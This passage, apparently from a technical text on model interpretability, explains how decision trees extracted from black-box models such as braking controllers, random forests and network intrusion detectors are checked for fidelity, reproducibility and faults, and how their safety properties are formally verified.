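Now suppose the model has a fault and fails to brake when the range is between 20 and 25 metres and the speed is between 27 and 29 metres per second, less than a second from a collision. These conditions cover 0.33% of inputs. They lie within a much larger leaf, which covers speeds above 26.25 metres per second and ranges up to 56.25 metres. The model brakes on 94% of the inputs in that leaf, so the majority vote labels the whole leaf "brake".

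The fault lowers the tree's overall fidelity only from 98.1% to 97.8%, although fidelity inside the pocket is zero. An engineer who compares the leaf with the 2-second rule will find nothing wrong.

To isolate the pocket, the tree would need four more tests, two on range and two on speed. Common settings can prevent the tree from adding them. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared twelve methods on 67 benchmark datasets. To keep the trees small, they generally required every leaf to contain at least 10% of the training cases. A leaf that large could not isolate a pocket containing only 0.33% of them.

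The engineer can find the fault by keeping the inputs for which the model's output differs from the leaf's label. Of 10,000 inputs sampled from the leaf, about 640 would be kept. About 170 of these would lie along the diagonal, where the staircase fits poorly, and the other 470 would lie in one small rectangle far from the diagonal.

Measures for continuous outputs can hide faults too. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. One type of flaw divided the predicted odds of a bad outcome by about 2.7 for a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients. An analyst's 42-term formula then imitated all 32 models. For the logistic regression models, the formula had almost the same form as the model without the flaw, so any large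 mismatch came from the flaw. The lowest R² among them was still 0.968. An engineer who accepted any R² above 0.95 would have approved the imitation of every flawed copy.

### Where the two disagree, and in which direction

A single fidelity figure should therefore come with separate figures for the hazardous regions. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) similarly recommends flagging the regions where a simple global model is unreliable. In the braking example, the engineer could sample only inputs with a time to collision under 1 second. The tree and the model disagree on 2.2% of these inputs. All of these disagreements come from the fault, because the region is too far from the diagonal for the staircase to cause any.

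The direction of the disagreements also matters. When an engineer uses the tree as evidence about the model, the worse error is for the tree to brake where the model doesn't, because this makes the model look safer than it is. If the tree were going to control the car, the dangerous error would be failing to brake when the model brakes.

This can make a tree with lower fidelity more useful. If the engineer lowers each range threshold to the lowest point of the diagonal in its band, the disagreement due to the staircase doubles to 3.75%, but the tree brakes only where the 2-second rule requires it. So if the tree brakes on an input and the model does not, the model has a fault.

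The engineer should also test the tree on inputs outside the range used to extract it. Above 30 metres per second, the eight-band tree keeps using its last threshold of 56.25 metres, while the model's threshold continues to rise. Between 30 and 40 metres per second, the tree and the model disagree on about 14% of inputs, and the tree fails to brake in a fifth of the cases that require it. If the car can reach these speeds, the engineer has to extract the tree again with a wider range of inputs.

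A tree whose predictions closely match the model's may still use different features. Mairhöfer and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 20 features, in which the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two features was present. RuleFit agreed best with the forest's predictions but differed considerably from the forest in the features it used. In two other simulations, the method that best reproduced the forest's use of features agreed least with its predictions. For a car that measures distance with both radar and lidar, the test inputs have to include cases where the two sensors disagree. Otherwise, a tree that tests the wrong sensor will have almost perfect fidelity.

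### How many queries it takes

As with rare failures, the chance of n independent queries without a disagreement is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and setting it to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on ε:

ε ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An engineer who runs 3,000 queries without a disagreement can claim that ε is at most 0.1%. The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one disagreement, 6.3/n with two and 10.5/n with five.

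The rule requires fresh inputs from the stated distribution. Successive frames of a recorded drive don't count as independent queries, because they are nearly identical. The limit is an average over the distribution, so ε could still be 100% in a small region. The pocket contains 1 input in 300, so about 900 queries give a 95% chance of hitting it. A pocket a hundred times smaller would take about 90,000 queries.

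A limit on the disagreement rate across all inputs is of very little use for rare hazards. If 10 of 10,000 test inputs have the ice flag set and the tree agrees with the model on all 10, the disagreement rate on ice could still be as high as 26%. Generating 3,000 icy inputs lowers that limit to 0.1% if the tree agrees with the model on all of them. This takes only computing time, because measuring fidelity doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

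The rule also assumes that the engineer fixed the tree before the test. Someone who searches through many trees will find some that match the sample by luck. Ozaki and colleagues allow for this with a standard theoretical framework called PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". If there are N possible trees, the chance that any tree with a disagreement rate above ε matches the model on all n queries is at most:

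N × (1 − ε)ⁿ

There are many more possible large trees than small ones, so larger trees need more queries for the same guarantee. Ozaki and colleagues extracted trees from language models that filled in "he" or "she" in sentences about a person's birth period, location and occupation. For trees with 18 tests, they calculated that 321 queries would guarantee an ε of at most 20% with 90% confidence if the tree made no mistakes on them. Allowing five mistakes raised the number to 401.

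These guarantees are too weak for safety work. There were only 360 possible sentences, so querying all of them would have given the exact fidelity. The theory also assumes that the original model can be written as a tree of the permitted kind, which is impossible if the model has a diagonal boundary. With a separate test set, 11 queries without a disagreement give the same guarantee as the 321, provided the tree was fixed in advance.

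Checking for perfect fidelity is difficult in general. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that deciding whether one tree is equivalent to a given tree ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Comparing two single trees is easy because a program only has to compare their leaves, and this comparison can show whether repeated extractions give the same result.

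### Whether a second extraction gives the same tree

Extraction uses random samples, so running it again on the same model can produce a different tree, even when fidelity is high. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) extracted five-level trees from one random forest 100 times. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of inputs on average, whether the limit on generated inputs per split was 10,000, 100,000 or a million. All 100 runs produced the same structure only when the limit was a million.

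Their algorithm estimates, at each split, how likely a fresh sample would be to favour a different test. It keeps generating inputs until that probability is low enough or it reaches the cap. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extended the idea to whole trees and other readable models. To choose reliably between the best tree and a rival, they need a sample of at least:

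n = 2z²σ²/d²

Here d is the average difference in loss between the two trees, σ is the standard deviation of that difference across inputs, and z is 1.645 for a 5% risk of a different choice. If σ is 0.5 and d is 0.01, the formula gives about 13,500 inputs. If d is 0.001, it gives 1.35 million. For two trees that differ only in whether they test radar or lidar range, d can be so small that no practical sample is large enough to choose between them. The engineer then has to include inputs where the radar and lidar ranges differ or treat the two tests as interchangeable.

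The 2022 experiments extracted trees of depth 3 from a fixed forest, again 100 times. On mammography data, the most common structure appeared in 44% of runs with 1,000 samples and in all runs with up to 100,000. On breast cancer data, the share rose from 11% to 94%. The breast cancer trees tested the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which carry much the same information, so some of the variation is probably due to trees using one of these measurements in place of another.

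In these percentages, two trees count as the same if they test the same features in the same positions, even if their thresholds differ. That is too lenient for a braking model. If the range threshold for one speed band varies between 36 and 44 metres across 20 extractions, the engineer should report that spread, not a single value. Bastani and colleagues use a stricter measure, under which two nodes match only if their thresholds are also equal. With 2,000 samples per split, 52% of nodes in their diabetes trees matched by that measure, compared with 67% for the larger samples described earlier.

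Trees with different structures can also make nearly the same decisions, so an unstable structure does not necessarily invalidate a finding. If most of the 20 trees fail to brake in the same region, the finding is probably not an accident of sampling. If only one does, the engineer can query the model directly in that region. Neither result applies to a retrained model, because these experiments kept the model fixed.

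### How large a tree people can follow

More leaves usually raise fidelity but make the tree harder to read. Published results give an idea of what small trees achieve:

| Source | Original model | Tree size | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craven and Shavlik | Neural networks for four problems | 9 to 12 tests on average | 86% to 96% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2018 | Random forest on simulated data | 5 levels | About 95% |
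| Zhou and colleagues, 2018 | Random forest for diagnosing depression | At most 5 questions per patient | 90% |

The depression tree replaces an 88-question survey, and the same structure appeared in 86 of 100 extractions. Disagreement on one patient in ten may be acceptable for initial screening, but it is far too high if the tree is used as evidence about a braking model.

Additional size often improves the fit only slightly. In Liu and Yang's experiment, a language model wrote formulas with a median of 128 terms, three times as many as the analyst's, but the mean R² rose only from 0.959 to 0.976.

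There is less evidence on how well people understand the trees. In the user study by Bastani and colleagues, most participants answered each question correctly on both the 31-node diabetes tree and a 15-node cart-pole tree. The eight-band braking tree also has 31 nodes, so a technically trained reader could probably follow it. The researchers did not vary tree size for a given problem, so their study can't show at what size people stop understanding a tree.

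They also checked whether the answers people should get from the tree were true of the original model. For the diabetes forest, all four answers they could check were true, compared with three of four for the rule list. Engineers can do the same by writing down each conclusion they draw from a tree, such as "the model always brakes below 20 metres at this speed", and querying the model to check it.

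Developers can also make the model easier to imitate. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) describes a training penalty that favours networks a small tree can represent. The extracted trees had shorter paths, and their fidelity was at least 0.90 in all cases but one. Developers can only use this penalty before the model is final, because it produces a different network that they have to test from the beginning.

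Another option is to put a linear formula in each leaf. Mairhöfer and colleagues compared twelve methods, and one of this type, SLIM, came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of 28 datasets with numerical outcomes. A leaf with the formula "2 × closing speed − range" could represent the whole braking boundary exactly, although readers would have to interpret formulas as well as tests. On the 13 largest datasets with classes, ordinary CART trees trained on the forest's outputs did best. This is encouraging for engineers, because they can generate as many labelled inputs as they like.

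The size limit applies only to trees that people have to read. A program can check 300 leaves against the 2-second rule as easily as 16, so the engineer can extract a small tree for reviewers and a much larger one for automated checks. Each tree needs its own fidelity figures.

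## Finding faults by reading the tree and the importance scores

Once an engineer knows how often the extracted tree disagrees with the original model, and where, reading the tree for faults can begin. Neither the tree nor the importance scores can establish a fault alone, so every finding has to end in a test of the model itself. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compare the importance scores with the ranking that the team wrote down in advance, and compare each branch of the tree with the requirements and with physical knowledge.
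2. Turn each suspicious branch into a prediction: a particular input, and the output that the model will give if the branch is right.
3. Run the original model on that input. If the prediction holds, run the model on many more inputs from the same branch to find out how far the fault extends.
4. Look for the cause, which is often in the training data, and repair the data or the model.
5. Extract a new tree, compute new scores and start again.

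### From a suspicious branch to a confirmed fault

Suppose developers train a new braking model on recorded drives. The 2-second rule does not involve ice, so they expect the ice flag to have an importance of zero, but it scores 0.01. The score doesn't show how the model uses the flag, but the tree has a branch with the tests "ice flag is 1" and "lidar range above 25 metres" that ends in a leaf marked "do not brake". This makes no physical sense, because a car needs more distance to stop on ice.

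At a distance of 40 metres and a closing speed of 25 metres per second, the time to collision is 1.6 seconds, so the model must brake. If the branch describes the model accurately, the model will brake when the flag is 0 and fail to brake when it is 1. The engineer runs both inputs because testing only the icy one could reveal a fault but wouldn't show that the flag causes it.

Suppose the engineer generates 1,000 icy inputs with ranges above 25 metres and times to collision under 2 seconds, and the model fails to brake on 900 of them, as predicted. The other 100 help to locate the real boundary of the fault, which probably differs a little from the tree's threshold.

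The fault comes from the recordings. Nobody drove faster than 12.5 metres per second on ice, so an obstacle more than 25 metres away never required braking. The model learned a shortcut that test data from the same drives cannot expose. The developers can record faster driving on an icy test track, or they can remove the flag from the inputs. Removing the flag eliminates the shortcut but also prevents the model from ever learning to brake earlier on ice. Either way, the developers keep the 900 failures as permanent tests for later versions.

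If the model had braked on both inputs, the engineer would have to work out why the tree was wrong. The branch may be an artefact of the extraction, or the model may respond to a combination of features that the tree simplifies. The test is still worth running when a feature has a low importance score, because correlated features and rare hazards can make such scores misleading.

### Interval rules from an F-15 flight controller

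NASA funded an early attempt to compare extracted rules with requirements. In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004) studied part of a flight control system that had flown on a modified F-15 fighter. One network, trained before flight, estimated how the aircraft responds to its controls. A second kept learning in the air so that the system could adapt to events such as an actuator failure. The researchers extracted rules from this second type, which is harder to verify because it changes after deployment.

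The network divides the input space into cells, each containing the inputs closest to one reference point. For each cell, the extraction method records the smallest and largest value of each feature among the training inputs in that cell. One resulting rule covers Mach numbers from 0.739 to 0.774, altitudes from 20,271 to 21,234, and narrow ranges for two angles, and gives a range for each output.

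Each rule covers a box of input values, like a leaf of a decision tree, but unlike leaves, the boxes leave gaps between them. For example, one published rule covers angles of attack from 1.2545 to 1.8311, and another covers 1.8323 to 2.1414. An input with an angle of 1.832 matches neither rule, although the network still produces an output for it.

Darrah and colleagues compared the intervals with the input ranges in the project's requirements. They describe a hypothetical fault that this could catch. If the developers start the network with reference points at zero, some cells may extend outside the flight envelope, because Mach number and altitude are never zero within their permitted ranges. However, the method takes its intervals from the training inputs, so a rule can exceed the permitted range only if the data do. For requirements that are hard to write down precisely, they suggest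 comparing the outputs of neighbouring rules to see whether the network's estimates change smoothly across the flight envelope.

The researchers measured agreement on the Iris dataset, a standard collection of measurements of 150 flowers from three species. The rules and the network agreed on 82% of the flowers and disagreed on about 27. The researchers were still working out how to measure the rules' accuracy on the flight data, which came from a simulator. A later, geometric version of the method produced rules that agreed 100% with a trained network of the same type. Even exact rules describe an adaptive network only at the moment of extraction, so the engineer has to extract them again as the network learns.

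### How TRUSTEE extracts and selects a tree

A more thorough use of extracted trees to find faults comes from network security. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called TRUSTEE that takes any model it can query, together with a dataset, and produces a small tree and a report. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the dataset and record its outputs.
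2. Draw a random sample of the records, for example 30%, and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Fit a CART tree to the training part. Find the test records on which the tree and the model disagree, and add copies of them to the dataset so that later trees are more likely to learn them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 50 times, and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. Prune this tree to the k branches that cover the most records. The suggested starting value of k is 10.
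6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, for example 10 times, and output the tree that agrees most often, on average, with the others.

With these settings, TRUSTEE grows 500 trees to produce a single tree. The last step protects against an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues skipped it and ran the tool 50 times on one model, the trees generally agreed well, but a few agreed with the others on only about 80% of inputs.

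TRUSTEE uses only the inputs in the dataset, whereas Trepan generates new ones. This suits a search for shortcuts, because a shortcut is a pattern in the data and every record is realistic. But the fidelity figure applies only to inputs like those in the dataset.

Pruning makes the tree readable but is risky for safety work. Jacobs and colleagues argue that branches covering few records often reflect overfitting and that users can ignore them, but a branch for a rare hazard would also cover few records. In one of their datasets, the test set had 680,000 records of one attack and 3 of another. Before extracting the tree, they balanced the training data so that each of the 14 classes had about 7% of the records, then retrained the model. An engineer who has to verify a fixed model cannot retrain it but can balance the inputs used for extraction.

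### What the trust report contains

TRUSTEE's report helps an expert look for three kinds of problem. To help find shortcuts, it shows the pruned tree with the number of records on each branch. If a few features are enough to classify most records, the model may be using a shortcut, although the task may also just be easy.

To look for spurious correlations (accidental links between features and classes), the user removes the most important features, retrains the model, extracts another tree and repeats. If accuracy hardly falls, Jacobs and colleagues take this as a strong sign of such correlations. This evidence is weaker when a system has deliberate redundancy, as the car does with its lidar and radar.

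The report also plots the values of the features in the main branches. An expert can compare these with real operating conditions and judge whether the model is likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs. Jacobs and colleagues stress that the report can only identify aspects of the model or data that need further investigation.

### Seven published models

They applied TRUSTEE to seven published models and found a confirmed or suspected problem in each:

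| Task | Original model | Fidelity | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting VPN traffic | Neural network | 1.00 | Shortcut in packet headers |
| Detecting Heartbleed attacks | Random forest | 0.99 | Misses attacks unlike those in the data |
| Detecting intrusions | nPrintML | 0.99 | Spurious correlations |
| Detecting Mirai attacks | Kitsune | 0.99 | Relies on traffic volume |
| Identifying operating systems | nPrintML | 0.99 | Possible failure on unfamiliar systems |
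| Identifying connected devices | Random forest | 0.99 | Likely shortcut through port numbers |
| Choosing video quality | Pensieve | 0.99 | Possible failure on unfamiliar conditions |

Jacobs and colleagues could only examine models whose results they could reproduce, so their sample is not representative. They note that the vast majority of published network security models are not fully reproducible.

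A neural network used the first 784 bytes of each recorded session to decide whether the traffic had passed through a VPN, an encrypted private connection. Its published precision and recall were close to 100%. The extracted tree matched all its decisions on the test cases with three checks, on bytes 43, 47 and 49. The researchers looked up these bytes in the raw data and found that the non-VPN samples always had an Ethernet header, while about 90% of the VPN samples did not. The missing header shifted the later bytes, so byte 49 held the protocol number in most VPN samples but part of a machine's hardware address in non-VPN samples. Neither value is related to whether traffic is encrypted.

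The researchers then tested the tree's prediction. They changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to imitate non-VPN samples, which should have made the network misclassify all of them. Nothing happened until they changed many more bytes:

| Bytes changed | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The three-test tree agreed with the network on every test case but misdescribed how the network reached its decisions, because the network could also use other shortcuts in the headers. With the first 128 bytes altered, the network's average recall was 0.555; guessing would give 0.5. Changing only the tree's three bytes had no effect because the other shortcuts remained, so permutation importance would probably have scored those bytes near zero. An engineer could have found the problem by shuffling all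 the header bytes together.

Heartbleed exploits a flaw in encryption software. The attacker sends a short message but declares a much greater length, and the server fills its reply with private data from its memory. The full tree extracted from the random forest had 899 nodes. After the researchers pruned it to three branches, its first test identified every Heartbleed record by the size of the largest packet in the server's replies. When they removed this feature, the total time between reply packets separated the attacks almost as well, because the recorded attacks had never closed their connections.

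The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection after stealing the data, and the forest detected none of them. The pruned tree did not reveal this serious fault. The new attacks had similar packet sizes to the old ones, so a tree that relied on packet size should still have caught them. The researchers found the fault because they also examined the second feature and the raw recordings.

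**Intrusion detection.** The nPrintML model, which uses each of 4,480 packet header bits as a feature, had an F1 score of 0.999 on a public dataset. The top of the extracted tree tested bits of the time-to-live field, a counter that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and falls by one at each router. In the dataset, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic came from inside, so the counter distinguished the two. The researchers removed these bits and other prominent features, retraining each time, and the model still scored 0.990 when only one header field remained.

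On traffic from a university campus, the average F1 score fell to 0.282. The model detected none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows, which are attempts to overload a server. Its F1 score for port scans, in which an attacker probes for open services, was 0.130. The tree also helps explain the low port-scan score, because it showed that the model recognised port scans by the absence of a second packet, and most scans on the campus had one. The researchers took the labels from another detection system's alerts, so some may be wrong, but such errors are unlikely to account for such a large drop.

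Kitsune learns patterns in normal network traffic and gives unusual traffic a high anomaly score. Jacobs and colleagues examined it on a recording of an attack by Mirai, malware that takes over connected devices. Although 115 features were available, a decision tree with only two tests, both on packet counts, reproduced the anomaly scores with an R² of 0.94. The recording had about 1,700 packets per minute before the attack and 12,800 during it, so Kitsune needed to detect little more than an increase in volume. An attack that sends packets slowly might go undetected.

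### Checking and repairing the findings

Other researchers have since found shortcuts in the same VPN data by different methods. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) searches for them with a statistic calculated on individual packets, without extracting a tree. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) finds that identifiers of individual connections may reveal the class, and that the shortcuts vary greatly between applications. These results support the conclusion that the data are flawed, but not the three-byte explanation of the flaw.

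Some of TRUSTEE's developers have argued that such problems are widespread. In the editorial *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues warn that AI is causing a credibility crisis in networking research. The VPN and intrusion models both had nearly perfect published scores, so it is reasonable to examine models with such scores first.

Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of netUnicorn*, carried out the whole cycle of finding and repairing faults. The team overlaps with TRUSTEE's, so this is a follow-up and not an independent replication. They trained four types of model to detect password-guessing attacks on data from a campus network, then tested them on data from several cloud services.

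| Round | F1 score in training | F1 score in the cloud | First test in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1.00 | 0.56 to 0.66 | Time to live |
| After first repair | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.61 to 0.78 | Initial TCP window size |
| After second repair | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.95 | Average segment size |

In the first round, almost all the machines that generated harmless traffic had the same time-to-live value. The researchers collected new data from a more varied set of machines, but the models then relied on the TCP window size instead, which indicates how much data the attacked server is ready to receive. For the second repair, the researchers changed the attack software to open a new connection for each guess and increased the amount and variety of harmless traffic. Because they made these changes together, the result doesn't show how much each one helped.

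They also tried repairs that took less work. Collecting more data in the original way gave F1 scores of at most 0.82. Removing the suspicious feature worked for some models but not others, with scores from 0.55 to 0.91. An engineer who removes a feature therefore has to extract another tree, because the model may have learned a new shortcut.

Other explanation methods would have identified the same features. When Beltiukov and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to 100 inputs, time to live ranked first for every one. They note that this alone could not establish that the models had learned a shortcut. Someone still had to inspect the network to find out why the value differed.

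### Why finding no fault proves little

Jacobs and colleagues note that with this method, confirming a single shortcut is enough to show that a model is unsound, but finding none does not show that it is sound, because soundness is a claim about every input. Proving that an arbitrary model has no such problem remains unsolved.

After the second repair, neither the trees nor LIME and SHAP revealed an obvious shortcut in the password-guessing models, but Beltiukov and colleagues warned that hidden biases might remain. When they tested detection with a different attack program, F1 scores fell to about 0.85 on average. The tree could not have revealed this weakness, because the data contained attacks from only one program. Retraining on attacks from both programs raised the scores to between 0.91 and 0.96.

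To confirm a shortcut, developers must show that the model uses the pattern and that the pattern can fail in the operating domain. For example, a braking model that relies on speeds being low on ice would be acceptable in a vehicle that physically cannot exceed 12.5 metres per second. Developers can therefore respond to a confirmed fault by retraining the model or by restricting its operating domain.

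### Whether people notice faults they do not suspect

All these searches depended on experts who knew the data well and had reason to be suspicious. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the user has no shortcut in mind. They trained image classifiers on two sets of X-rays and one of dog photographs, after adding a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images changed the output to that class more than 85% of the time.

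Heatmaps highlight the parts of an image that affect a model's output. They could locate the tag when the researchers knew what to look for. In estimating bone age from X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map of the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But the similarity was still 0.46 to 0.61 for models that did not use the tag, so the maps could raise false alarms. All the heatmap methods worked poorly on the blurred background.

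The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for deployment. A rating of 1 meant "definitely not" and 5 meant "definitely". These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Model with shortcut, no warning | Model with shortcut, user warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
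| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The concept test measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user specifies, such as stripes. Without a warning, heatmaps and concept tests made people less enthusiastic about the faulty model, but their median rating never fell below neutral. People rejected the model only when they had both a warning and the concept test.

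Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of this result. They show that the similarity measures used by Adebayo and colleagues can give almost the same score to an ideal heatmap and to random noise. Cardozo and colleagues trained a classifier to judge from an explanation whether the underlying model used a shortcut. On simple artificial images, it was right 71% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations therefore contained useful information, but often in a form that people could not see. However, the classifier had learned from other models with the same planted shortcut, and an engineer looking for an unknown fault has no such examples.

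Neither study tested extracted trees or permutation importance, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend beyond images. A tree has a clear advantage over a heatmap in that it names features and gives thresholds. Reading "time to live at most 63" can lead someone to question the model when a bright patch on an X-ray may not. But someone who doesn't know what time to live measures will see nothing wrong with the branch. A shortcut can also be spread over many features, as in the VPN data, and a small tree will then contain only some of them.

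### How data scientists over-trust their tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data in tables, which is closer to the braking example. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), they planted several common problems in a dataset and gave it to 11 data scientists, along with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Each participant used either SHAP or a generalized additive model, a readable model that plots a separate curve for each feature.

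On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the 6 issues. One of the six closely resembled a shortcut. The researchers had replaced the true age of 10% of the high earners with 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned it. One of the other seven commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Three participants noticed that two features contained the same information about education, and only one noticed that three categories of government employee were duplicates. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

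In a survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw false explanations, in which the feature names had been rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were not significantly more likely to express suspicions or oppose deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready to deploy. Participants with more machine learning experience gave lower ratings.

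Kaur and colleagues' participants read the additive model's plots more accurately than SHAP's, which suggests that the form of an explanation matters. People might also read a tree more accurately than a list of scores, but the study tested neither trees nor permutation importance. Jacobs and colleagues call for user studies with network operators, and their own case studies were done by researchers looking for faults. Until someone tests whether readers can find an unknown fault in a tree, it would be unwise to assume that they do much better than Kaur's participants.

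A clean result should reassure the team only a little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the engineers think there is a 50% chance that the model has a certain kind of fault. If readers find 42% of such faults (2.5 out of 6) and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 37%.

Several people can read the tree independently before they discuss it. If each reader had the same chance of finding each planted issue as the participants in Kaur's study, three readers would together find about 4.2 of the 6 on average. They would still miss the duplicated categories about three times out of four, so adding readers cannot fully replace knowledge of how the data were produced.

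A team can also measure how often its readers detect faults. The developers train copies of the model with known faults, such as an ice flag that suppresses braking, and extract a tree from each. They mix these with trees from copies without planted faults and give them all to readers who don't know which is which. The readers' hits and false alarms show how well they find faults of the planted kinds, but faults that nobody thought to plant may be harder to find. For models that take images or text, engineers can train a tree on the original model's errors, which directs the search towards inputs where that model is known to fail.

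## Proving properties of the tree and applying them to the model

Reading a tree can reveal faults, but it cannot show that there are none. A program can determine whether the tree has any faults by checking every leaf, but extending the result to the original model is much harder.

### Checking every leaf

To check a requirement, the engineer first describes the combinations of input and output that would break it. For the 2-second rule, this forbidden region contains every input with a range below twice the closing speed and the output "do not brake". The program then works through the tree:

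1. List the leaves, with the lower and upper limits of every feature in each leaf's box.
2. Set aside the leaves whose output cannot break the requirement. Here, these are the leaves marked "brake".
3. For each remaining leaf, test whether its box overlaps the forbidden region.
4. If no box overlaps it, the requirement holds for every input. If one does, return an input from the overlap as a counterexample.

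The third step is easy for a linear requirement, because the program only has to evaluate the most dangerous corner of each box, as in the earlier check by hand. If a weighted sum such as range − 2 × speed must not be negative, this corner is at the lower limit of each feature with a positive weight and the upper limit of each feature with a negative weight. Curved requirements need a solver or a further division of the boxes.

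The eight-band tree from the earlier fidelity example fails this check. In its fastest band, from 26.25 to 30 metres per second, it brakes only at ranges up to 56.25 metres. At the worst corner of the leaf above that threshold, the ratio of range to speed is 56.25/30, or 1.875 seconds. An input just inside the leaf, such as 57 metres and 29.5 metres per second, is a counterexample for the tree. The original model brakes on this input, so the violation comes from the tree's staircase approximation.

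If the engineer raises each threshold to the highest point of the diagonal in its band, which is 60 metres in the fastest one, the ratio at the worst corner becomes exactly 2 seconds in all eight "do not brake" leaves, and the program proves that the tree always obeys the 2-second rule. But the model with the small fault is still dangerous, because it fails to brake between 20 and 25 metres at 27 to 29 metres per second. The tree does brake there, so the proof about the tree is still correct.

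A proof also has to use the same arithmetic as the deployed software, because rounding can send an input near a threshold down the other branch. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built VoTE, a tool that checks trees and tree ensembles. It uses the same 32-bit numbers as the software libraries it supports and adds them in the same order.

### Controllers that act many times

The requirement for a policy usually concerns where the system ends up after many decisions, since a tree can make an acceptable decision at every step and still cause an accident.

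Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. Once a second, a tree checks the range and brakes at 5 m/s² if it is at most 55 metres. This tree obeys the 2-second rule, which at 20 metres per second requires braking only below 40 metres. To find out whether the car can hit the obstacle, the program starts with all ranges from 50 to 70 metres and splits this interval at the threshold. Cars that start at 55 metres or less brake at once and stop after 40 metres. The others keep their speed for a second, which leaves them 35 to 50 metres away. They then brake and also need 40 metres to stop, so those that started between 55 and 60 metres away hit the obstacle. Raising the threshold to 60 metres would prevent this.

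*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of analysis. The program starts with a box that contains all permitted starting states and cuts it along the boundaries of the leaves, so the tree takes a single action in each piece. It uses the equations of motion to move each piece forward one step, encloses the result in a new box, and checks whether any part of that box is unsafe. It then repeats the process.

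The amount of computation grows quickly because a tree with L leaves can cut every box into as many as L pieces at every step. The program discards a box if another box with the same action contains it, which reduces the work without changing the result. Because the enclosing boxes are slightly too large, an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm, but a "safe" verdict is still a proof.

König and colleagues tested six trees for the cart-pole problem, three extracted with VIPER and three trained directly as trees. All six averaged at least 490 out of 500. The program proved all of them safe for 10 steps, the length of the earlier proof by Bastani and colleagues, but none for 200 steps. For one tree, the proof covered only 27 steps. For another, the researchers sampled 100 million starting states and found 12 that led to a failure within 200 steps. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a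 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start.

The counterexamples can also help repair a tree. VESPA traces each one back to earlier states and continues training from there. In a second control problem, where a car has to swing its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start. The same procedure without counterexamples succeeded in 46 runs. On cart-pole, the average length of the proof rose from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423. Most of these runs ended because the verification ran out of memory, even though cart-pole has only four features. All such proofs assume that the equations of motion are correct.

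### Verifying drone policies through trees

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, used trees to draw conclusions about neural networks. Their networks control a team of simulated drones that has 200 steps to capture three fixed targets on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Each drone observes its surroundings and sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within 8 cells. Two drones collide if they occupy the same cell. The procedure has four stages:

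1. Calculate 50 features from each drone's observations, such as its distance from the nearest target and the messages it has received.
2. Record 100,000 decisions from 1,000 episodes, and train a CART tree for each drone to imitate its network.
3. Translate the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability that a random process reaches a given kind of state.
4. Use PRISM to check 18 properties, of which 5 concern safety, 6 concern progress towards the goal and 7 concern cooperation.

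With five drones, the trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of 20,000 held-out decisions. The engineered features were essential, since trees trained on only the 14 raw observations reached 78.2%. Adding spatial features raised this to 89.4%, and adding communication features raised it to 94.7%. Each tree had a depth of 15 and about 1,800 internal nodes, which is far too large to read but still suitable for automatic checking. Increasing the depth to 20 more than doubled the trees' size and raised agreement only to 98.3%.

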